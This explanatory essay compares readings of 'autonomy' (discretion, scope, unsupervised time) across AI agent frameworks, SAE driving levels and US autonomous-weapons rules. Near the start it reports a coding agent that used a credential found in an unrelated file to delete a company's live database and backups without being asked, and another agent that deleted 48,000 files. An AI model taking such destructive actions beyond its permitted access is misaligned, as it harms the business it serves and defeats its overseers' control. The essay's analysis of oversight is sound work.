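# Whether autonomy in AI risk frameworks should measure discretion, scope or unsupervised time

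## What can "autonomy" mean when people grade AI risk?

In AI risk, autonomy means roughly the degree to which a system acts without people directing it. Carmakers, militaries, governments and AI companies all grade systems by autonomy, often to apply stricter rules to the higher grades. But they do not all measure the same thing, so the ranking of two systems can reverse when the definition changes.

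Which of two coding agents (AI models that write and run code in repeated steps towards a goal) is more autonomous can depend on what "autonomy" means. Imagine that one works unsupervised for 40 minutes in a sealed test folder, with no internet connection, no company data and no way to alter anything outside the folder. The other works unsupervised for two minutes but has access to a live database that a business runs on. If autonomy means unsupervised time, the folder agent has twenty times as much. If it means how much the agent could affect, the database agent has far more. If it means how much the agent decides for itself, the answer depends on what people told each agent to do. If the folder agent is following a sixty-step written procedure and the database agent has been told only to sort out a login problem, the database agent has more autonomy in this sense too. If their instructions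 are swapped, the folder agent has more, even though each agent's running time and access are unchanged.

The database agent has a real counterpart. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on April 24, 2026. Cursor had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, and had run into a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete some storage, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, whose setup required no confirmation. Railway later restored the data. A few months afterwards, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported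 that another coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built on a *model*, a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output, usually more text. The model becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as a code runner or a browser, and lets it use them in repeated steps towards a goal. The software that connects them is the *scaffold*, which supplies the tools, memory and permissions and runs the loop of steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and breaks the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. At PocketOS, Claude Opus 4.6 was the model and Cursor supplied the scaffold. In a plain chat window with no tools, the same model could have recommended deleting the database but could not have deleted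 it.

There is no standard definition of an agent, and the competing definitions suggest different ideas of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses a person's absence. Anthropic's describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which stresses who makes the choices.

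### Discretion, scope and unsupervised time

*Discretion* is how much the system decides for itself about what to do and how, because no instruction or person has already decided it. A chatbot asked for a poem about anything has a great deal of discretion, since it chooses the subject, form, length and every word. It has almost no scope or unsupervised time, because the poem changes nothing outside the chat window and the user reads it at once. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media authority, contrasts an agent with a detailed operating procedure, which has few decisions to make at each stage, with an agent told to use its own judgment, which can define its own plan. Some discretion is hard to avoid. OpenAI expects its models to fill in details autonomously where instructions run out, while taking care over side effects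 in the real world.

*Scope* is the range of actions, resources, settings and people that the system can affect. A payroll program has wide scope because it moves money into ten thousand bank accounts, even though people set every amount beforehand and an accountant approves each batch before it goes out. IMDA calls this "action-space" and grades it by which systems the agent's tools can reach (a sandbox that cannot affect other systems, the organisation's internal systems, or outside services) and whether the agent can only read data there or also change it. An agent that can operate a whole computer and browser has a very wide action-space, since it can take any action that a person could at the same machine.

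*Unsupervised time* is how long a system acts before someone who could stop it or reverse its actions is in a position to notice. A thermostat in an empty holiday house can run unsupervised all winter, even though it follows one rule and controls one boiler. Roboticists have long used "autonomy" in this sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reports that the field generally uses the word to mean that a machine can keep working for a long time without an operator. The paper also gives a software example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums with no user watching.

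Unsupervised time can be much shorter than running time. If an engineer watches the 40-minute run in the test folder and can halt it at any moment, the unsupervised time is a few seconds. But watching counts only if the watcher can intervene. According to ICAEW, the English accountancy body, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring Cursor when it deleted the data but could do nothing about it. Railway could restore the data but was not watching, so under the definition the deletion was hardly supervised at all.

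### Why published definitions do not line up

Several authors have noticed that the word "autonomy" covers too much, and they usually split it into two concepts. IMDA separates action-space from autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy and agency as independent axes. It defines autonomy as the amount of human involvement the system requires, and agency as the system's reach, including the information it can access. Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

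All of these schemes give scope its own name, but what they still call "autonomy" mixes discretion with unsupervised time. IMDA's autonomy depends both on how detailed the agent's instructions are and on how closely a person is involved. Those often move together, since an agent that stops for approval at every step has little discretion and little unsupervised time. But an agent that follows a rigid procedure all night with nobody on duty is barely autonomous by the first measure and highly autonomous by the second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also combines the two. It treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates "independently of human direction and oversight", where direction bears on discretion and oversight bears on unsupervised time.

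Other researchers count scope as part of autonomy. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight, and treat both as parts of autonomy. If a company gives its agent access to a live database and changes nothing else, the agent should become more autonomous by their method, whereas IMDA's should record a larger action-space and the same autonomy. Neither method is wrong, but "highly autonomous" means something different in each.

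Using the word "agency" instead does not solve the problem, because its meaning also varies between papers. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses it to mean reach, while Feng and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which tools can widen or narrow. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causes, greater agency means greater autonomy, because autonomy is the only component of agency that the scenarios vary.

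### Capability, permission and practice

There is a second ambiguity, independent of the first. "How much can this agent affect?" could refer to what the agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do, or what it does when people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the first two in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, writing that a system's effects depend on what it can do and also on "the actions it is permitted to take". Feng and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. A very capable agent acts with little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They therefore treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, which does not simply follow from how good the model is.

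What an AI system does in practice can differ from both what it is capable of and what it is permitted to do. Anthropic compared its usage data with a capability estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission for each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. New users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. In practice, the median stretch of work between Claude Code's starting and stopping lasted about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. The ratio between the five hours and the 45 seconds means little, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task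 and Anthropic's is elapsed time. The two figures measure different things, but either could be reported as how long AI can work alone.

Three measures, each with three readings, make nine things that a grade of autonomy might report.

| | Capability | Permission | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | Could it turn a one-line goal into a workable plan? | Which choices do its instructions leave open? | Which choices did it make without asking? |
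| **Scope** | Which systems and people could it affect if it had the access? | Which tools, accounts and budgets may it use? | What did it read, change, spend or delete? |
| **Unsupervised time** | How long could it keep working usefully without help? | How long may it run before it must stop or ask? | How long did it run before someone able to intervene was in a position to notice? |

Different graders would classify the PocketOS deletion differently. On discretion, what the agent was permitted to do differed from what it did. Its instructions, as Gizmodo quotes them, told it never to guess. They also told it never to run destructive git commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asked. The agent then deleted a database that nobody had asked it to touch. The deletion was a call to a cloud provider and not strictly a git command, so even what the agent was permitted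 to do is open to interpretation. Cursor produced an apologetic explanation afterwards, but this is poor evidence of why it acted because, as Live Science points out, such text comes from patterns in the training data and the conversation so far.

The agent's scope depended on whether a grader counted the access it was meant to have or the access it actually had. Its task belonged in the staging environment, but its key, according to Futurism, carried "blanket authority" that no one at the company knew existed. In the same cell of the table, a grader who asked PocketOS what the agent was meant to reach would have recorded its scope as a test environment, while one who tried the key would have recorded it as the whole business.

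A developer can also fill in the permission column for all three measures in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the assistant and the user both understand. It covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, data, access) and when the assistant must pause. OpenAI suggests recording these with fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when it runs out the assistant must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, an assistant about to book a business trip to London first proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI's "scope" is therefore much broader than the measure of the same name. It also describes only what the assistant is permitted to do, and OpenAI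 acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### What a threshold would cover

These distinctions start to matter once a grade triggers a duty. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities or uses to required safeguards. Such policies grade autonomy, among other things. One danger that motivates them is *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably stop, correct or direct an AI system, though writers differ on where it begins.

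Suppose a company promises extra monitoring for any agent that can run unsupervised for more than half an hour. Only the folder agent qualifies. If the promise instead covers any agent that can change live customer data, only the database agent qualifies. If it covers any agent that plans its own steps, the answer depends on the wording of two prompts. A *recommender*, a system that ranks or selects items for people who then choose what to do with them, is even harder to classify. The one behind a popular video site would fall under a scope rule that counted the people affected, but not under one that counted the files and accounts it could alter.

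Anthropic's usage data shows the same sorting problem. Its researchers had Claude score nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for autonomy and separately for risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. A safeguard that applied from an autonomy score of 7 would cover the reminders but not the chemicals, and one that applied from a risk score of 4 would do the opposite. The scores are rough, but good enough to show that the two scales order the same actions differently. Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparison, some of the actions may have been simulations, and "risk" here means the harm if something goes wrong, which is not identical to scope.

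The choice of reading also determines when a threshold can apply. A company can test capability before it releases a model. Permission depends on the scaffold, so an assessor has to wait until someone has built one, although Stein and colleagues can then score its code without running the agent. Practice can be observed only once people are using the system. Anthropic says autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model" but emerges from the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. If so, a framework that grades a model's autonomy before release is measuring something different from the autonomy users will later see. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that Feng and colleagues quoted in 2025, linked "low-level autonomous capabilities" to significantly higher risk. That phrase belongs in the capability column, but it could refer to any of the three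 rows.

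## What do the driving automation levels measure?

The best-known scale of machine autonomy grades driving systems from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. Carmakers, journalists and lawmakers use these levels, and several proposals for grading AI agents imitate them. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE first issued J3016 in 2014, and the April 2021 revision is still current.

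The levels in J3016 grade "driving automation", meaning how much of the work of driving a system does and what that leaves for a person. J3016 deliberately avoids the word "autonomous". It explains that robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, which is close to discretion. Other people then broadened it to cover anything automated. Some now reserve it for level 5, while some US state laws apply it from about level 3. As a legal concept, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

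### The parts of driving

The levels divide up the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes what J3016 calls the strategic part of driving, which is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by what route.

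That exclusion leaves a large part of discretion out of the scale. A taxi that drives to the address its passenger typed in could have the same level as one that picks its own destinations. SAE International acknowledges that a ride-hailing fleet may automate its timing, routes and even choice of destination, but regards this as carrying out purposes that the fleet's dispatcher has set.

Watching and responding are together called *object and event detection and response*. This includes noticing a cyclist, recognising her as a cyclist, preparing to brake and braking. A system can keep a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the car in front while doing only a little of this, so a driver has to notice and respond to the events that the system cannot recognise.

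*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. It may end in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, since a system may have one without the other. In one of its examples, a system that drives in freeway traffic jams meets a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who performs the fallback by taking over and steering around the wreck. In another, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault and performs its own fallback by turning on its hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and calling for help.

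The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving automation feature is designed to work. It can be very narrow. J3016 describes a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph, and a truck that runs during the day along one prescribed route between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away.

A system has a level above 0 only if it does some of this work on a *sustained* basis. J3016 requires the system to keep working between events on the road and to respond to them when they happen, but it sets no minimum duration. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it intervenes for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, even if it holds a car's speed for three hours, because it does not respond to other traffic.

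### Levels 0 to 5

The level follows from who does each part of the work.

| Level and name | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who takes over if something goes wrong? | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| **1** Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
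| **2** Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **3** Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive when alerted | Limited |
| **4** High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| **5** Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driving automation levels don't measure a single quantity, because different steps up the scale change different things. At levels 1 and 2 the system takes on steering and speed, at level 3 it also monitors the road, and at level 4 it also handles its own failures. Between levels 4 and 5 only the domain changes, and the division of work stays the same.

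Discretion over the driving itself increases up to level 3 and then stays the same, because systems at levels 3, 4 and 5 all perform the whole dynamic driving task. Scope affects the level only at the step from 4 to 5. The levels do not specify an amount of unsupervised time, but they affect how long it could be. The driver should watch throughout at level 2 but may look away at level 3, so an error that the system does not detect and nobody in the car can feel could go unnoticed for some time.

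The levels also affect how quickly a person can stop the system. Up to level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay. J3016 gives the example of a car in a fast, tightly spaced convoy, which may delay handing over control until it has left the convoy because a human driver might not be able to hold the gap safely. Some driverless vehicles have no working steering wheel or pedals, and a passenger may have only an emergency lever.

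SAE International describes the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role as "orthogonal", and says that it "collapses these two axes" into one number for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to state both the level and the domain, for example "level 3, in heavy traffic on designated freeways". "Level 4" alone means that the domain is limited, but it could be one car park or a whole country. Level 5 has an unlimited domain, but this covers only the roads and conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage within one region of the world, so a level 5 car may still have to pull over in a white-out.

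### A campus shuttle and a motorway car

Suppose a driverless shuttle circles a university campus at 12 mph. It runs only in daylight on a fixed one-mile loop, and it stops by itself if anything fails. This shuttle is at level 4. A car that steers and keeps its distance from other traffic for 300 miles of motorway at 60 mph, while its driver watches the road, is at level 2.

The shuttle has the higher level only because its design does not need anyone to watch the road or take over. The car ranks higher on most other measures that someone new to the scale might guess it uses. The car steers for five hours, while the shuttle finishes its loop in five minutes, and it covers 300 times the distance of one loop. It can use far more roads. It also travels five times as fast, so it carries 25 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram and a mistake could do more damage. People chose the destination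 in both cases.

The shuttle's higher level also doesn't show that its software is better. J3016 notes that level 4 vehicles have existed for decades as airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep everything else out. A level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build.

Suppose the woman falls asleep for ten minutes, and a test operator sits in the campus shuttle with a hand on the stop button. The car's unsupervised time is now ten minutes and the shuttle's is a second or two. Neither level changes, because under J3016 a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver, and a level 4 design remains level 4 while a test operator supervises it.

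Manufacturers assign driving automation levels, and nobody measures them. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. A level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the person's role depends on that design and the manufacturer's instructions. A car designed for level 5 does not automatically drop to level 4 if it meets a road it cannot handle.

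By assigning a level, the manufacturer tells people which parts of driving they may stop doing and implies that the system can do them. A level therefore does not fit neatly into the category of capability, permission or practice. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Driving Automation Definitions*, calls the combination of level and domain a promise to the public about what the feature can do. That promise can be broken, and finding out whether it has been requires evidence beyond the level and domain.

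### Criticisms of the levels

#### The numbers look like a ranking

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of complaints about J3016. The researchers Stayton and Stilgoe, for example, object that the scale implies that automation grows in a straight line, replacing human tasks one by one, and that more of it is better. But SAE's document itself describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". They are names for categories, so fractions such as 2.5 have no meaning. The researcher Liza Dixon, quoted in The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021), cited that passage to explain why the levels are not a race and why "L2+" is meaningless.

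SAE's answer is only partly convincing. J3016 says that a higher level does not mean greater merit or more sophisticated technology, and the airport shuttle is an example. But the levels do have an order. A level 3 system does everything a level 2 system does and also watches the road, and J3016 mentions a "step-wise progression through the levels". A reader can therefore conclude that a level 4 system does more of the driving than a level 2 system, but not that it drives better or is more dangerous. Kim and colleagues suggest either dropping the numbers or making it much clearer that they are names.

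#### The level 3 handover

At level 3 a person may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive. J3016 compares this to noticing a telephone ring without having been monitoring the phone. After alerting the person, the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". The person then has to look up, understand the situation and drive on or bring the car to a safe stop.

The level does not measure whether people can reliably take over when alerted. Someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still officially the person ready to take over. If they do not respond, the car may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on, but SAE treats that as a function of the vehicle and leaves it out of the level. Two level 3 cars could therefore behave very differently when nobody responds to an alert.

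SAE International would reply that J3016 sets no requirements and does not rate performance. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback, it is not level 4, but that does not show that it is unsafe. This is a fair defence of a classification. It is less helpful to a regulator who wants to let drivers look away at level 3, because that rule would depend on a human check whose reliability the level does not measure.

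The boundary between levels 2 and 3 has also become harder for drivers to see. Kim and colleagues note that some level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel and can change lanes without the driver prompting them. To a driver this looks much like level 3, but the driver still has to watch the road.

#### Marketing

Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no level 3 car had yet gone on sale in Europe. Another study they cite found that four vehicles out of ten used the word "pilot" in the names of level 2 features. Some suppliers advertise "L2+", a level that does not exist. The owners' manuals the researchers examined, including those for Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, did not use the levels. Buyers may therefore see the levels in advertising but not in the manual that tells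 them what they have to do.

This evidence shows that buyers are confused, but not that SAE's numbers confused them. Names such as "pilot" come from carmakers, and anyone who understood the levels would have known that a level 2 car needs a driver. The study's own findings come from a workshop with seven European experts and from documents chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how common each misunderstanding is. Kim and colleagues also recognise that SAE wrote J3016 for specialists, and that much of the trouble arises because it reaches a wider audience.

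SAE's defenders say that J3016 does what it was meant to do. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the latest revision, a member of the project describes J3016 as a kind of constitution that settles the fundamentals and leaves other SAE groups to write more detailed definitions that agree with it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, argues that J3016 first gave engineers a common vocabulary and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation.

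### Proposed replacements

Smith keeps the levels but rewrites them in plain language, addressed to the person in the car. Level 2 becomes "You're driving, but you're assisted with both steering and speed". At level 3 you are not driving, but for safety you will have to if prompted. At level 4 you may also have to drive if prompted, but only to reach your destination. You may crash if you ignore a level 3 prompt, whereas ignoring a level 4 prompt leaves you parked somewhere inconvenient. SAE's names for these levels, "conditional" and "high", do not convey that difference.

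Other proposals replace the numbered levels with modes. According to Kim and colleagues, Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme, uses three: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, adopted the same three and defined each by what the driver has to do. A European project called MEDIATOR merged levels 1 and 2 into one mode and levels 3 and 4 into another. This is simpler, but merging levels 3 and 4 hides the difference between a car that may need its driver within seconds and one that can always stop safely by itself.

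All of these still grade the division of work, so none would measure how far a vehicle can go or how long it runs without anyone watching. Kim and colleagues recommend a larger change, with one dimension for the system's capabilities and domain and another for the human's role and responsibilities. Some scales for unmanned vehicles already use several axes. But even this design would put skill and scope in one dimension, even though a skilled system in a small domain is very different from a clumsy one in a large domain. Kim and colleagues concede that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to devise. An earlier study they cite tested alternative names and found no best term for level 2, 3 or 4.

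SAE may revise the levels. The international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent to J3016, and its catalogue entry lists it as due for revision. Neither organisation has published a successor.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars drive without anyone in the driver's seat, but only in certain areas, which makes them level 4.

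Their safety record is good. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injury, regardless of fault, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death.

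*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found fewer crashes. It examined 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated which were serious enough for the police to record. It counted 64 for Waymo's cars in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The 68% reduction in crashes that police would record is not directly comparable with the 82% reduction in crashes that hurt someone.

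None of this follows from the cars being level 4. If they had crashed 82% more often than people, they would still have been level 4, because Waymo would still have designed them to drive and handle failures without a person. The figures describe what the cars did in particular places. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets (roads other than freeways). If the 2026 figures use the same comparison, they are weak evidence about freeway driving. The record may also vary between cities, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

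On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that one had tried to pass a traffic break, in which police hold vehicles back. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the California order did not cover.

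The order is consistent with the crash record. A car can be much safer than a human driver across millions of miles of city streets and still handle freeway roadworks badly, and the problem would barely affect its average over all those miles. The department responded by changing where the cars may go. Their automation level and the division of work between car and passenger stayed the same.

Strictly, the order did not change the operational design domain either, because J3016 defines that as the conditions a system is designed for. California reduced the scope in which Waymo's cars were permitted to operate. J3016 makes a similar distinction at level 5, where a car that could drive anywhere keeps its level even if the law forbids it to cross a border.

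A level 4 vehicle can receive human help without human supervision. In one of J3016's examples, a driverless vehicle meets unexpected construction, reports that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path from a person at a remote site. SAE calls this *remote assistance*, and the vehicle remains at level 4 because it still does all the driving. But the vehicle gets help only when it detects that it cannot manage a situation. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not request help, and level 4 does not require anyone to be watching.

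## What do military rules on autonomous weapons measure?

The main US military rule on autonomous weapons classifies a weapon by a single decision, the selection of targets, whereas the driving levels divide a whole task between a person and a system. The rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using such weapons. The department, now also called the Department of War, first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. According to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

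### Three classes of weapon

An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it, and selecting one means identifying it, or a specific group it belongs to, for engagement.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects its own targets but is designed to let an operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

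A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is supposed to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself on the final approach.

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, used the term "human operator", while the 2023 definition uses only "operator". But the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so an AI system that approved another system's targets would still not count as one.

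Most autonomous weapons need a *senior review*, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

| Class | Who selects the target? | Must an operator be able to end an attack? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous** | Operator | Not under the definition | No |
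| **Operator-supervised autonomous** | Weapon | Yes | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| **Other autonomous** | Weapon | Not under the definition | Yes, unless it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |

Suppose a warship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A sailor switches it on, watches a screen and can stop it within a second, but the gun picks which objects to fire at. Suppose also that a pilot chooses an enemy ship and fires a missile at it. The missile flies for ten minutes with no radio link, so nobody can call it back. The directive classes the gun as autonomous and the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected only the missile's target, even though the missile's unsupervised time is about 600 times as long.

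Scope does not separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones either. A cruise missile programmed to hit one power station could black out a city and still be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the power station. Most kinds of discretion don't affect the classification. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, drones adjusted their flight paths after losing radio contact, prioritised targets and detonated by themselves. But operators had selected the final target groups on their screens, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, so the drones still count as semi-autonomous.

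### How specific must the operator's choice be?

Even an operator who marks six tanks by a bridge may let the weapon select which to hit first. One who orders an attack on any tank in the valley also lets it select which tanks to hit. The Department of Defense draws its boundary between these two orders. It defines a *specific target group* as a discrete group, such as a particular tank formation or flotilla of ships, and excludes a whole class or type of target, such as every tank of one model.

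#### The Harpy

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars as early as the 1990s. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its crew decides to attack a type of target, radars, in some area, and the drone chooses the individual radar.

The Harpy has little discretion in any broader sense, since it searches for one kind of signal and attacks the source. A modern drone might plan its own route, avoid air defences and see through camouflage, but attack only the truck its operator marked. That drone decides far more for itself than the Harpy does, yet it falls into the lower class. This is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's reading that the classes depend on the operator's role in targeting, not on the weapon's sophistication.

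A crew's tactics might also change the Harpy's class. The directive counts homing munitions that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, it can detect only targets the operator selected. A crew that knew of exactly one radar on a small island and sent a Harpy to search only there could reasonably say they had selected that radar. They could not say so if they sent one to search 10,000 square kilometres for several hours. The area and duration of a search can therefore affect who counts as having selected the target.

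#### The formation that scatters

Just Security also gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have separated to find cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

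Whether the drones count as semi-autonomous depends on how they identify the tanks. If they have kept every tank in view since the commander's decision, they are still attacking the tanks the commander chose. If they have to look for anything nearby that resembles a tank, they are choosing targets by type, and the weapon has changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight. According to Just Security, searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even inside a fixed area. It asks the Pentagon to clarify the definition.

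Most of the difficulty comes from the delay between a person choosing a target and the weapon reaching it. A tank driving at 30 km/h can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes the circle is only about three square kilometres, which is far less likely to contain other tanks. The definition doesn't mention unsupervised time, but the longer a weapon travels after a person has chosen its target, the less that choice may determine what it hits.

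### A weapon that could choose but may not

Anduril, a US defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. The company has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. The Altius is plausibly capable of acting as an autonomous weapon, but its users permit it to act only as a semi-autonomous one. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon acts autonomously depends partly on "the choice to let it do so".

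The two definitions use different tests, so they do not settle the matter. An autonomous weapon is defined by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is defined by intent, as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users intend it never to, could fit both.

A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if none of its modes is intended to make it work as an autonomous weapon. If the Altius had a setting for choosing targets whenever the radio failed, it would need the review even if its users normally approved every attack. Commanders also need senior approval before they modify or use a weapon in a way that would require the review. These rules are sensible, but they depend heavily on what someone intends, and the physical difference between the two classes could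 be one line in a settings file. The human decision also protects people only if the operator examines what the drone proposes.

Classifying a weapon by what it did in battle is even harder. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the potential use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. In Libya the drones reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. STM disputes this. To classify the drones, we would need to know whether a person had picked out those convoys and fighters before the attack. The missing data link is not enough to tell, because the pilot's missile has no link either.

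*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, is inconsistent about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. It says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### Time and area as design limits

The directive does not classify weapons by scope or unsupervised time, but it sets requirements for both. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Before development begins, officials in the senior review must verify that the design meets these requirements.

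The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intends, but sets no maximum for either. A drone meant to search two square kilometres for 20 minutes must not move on to the next town or keep searching until evening. If the commander intends it to search a whole province for a week, the same requirement permits that, although the law of war and the other safety rules still apply.

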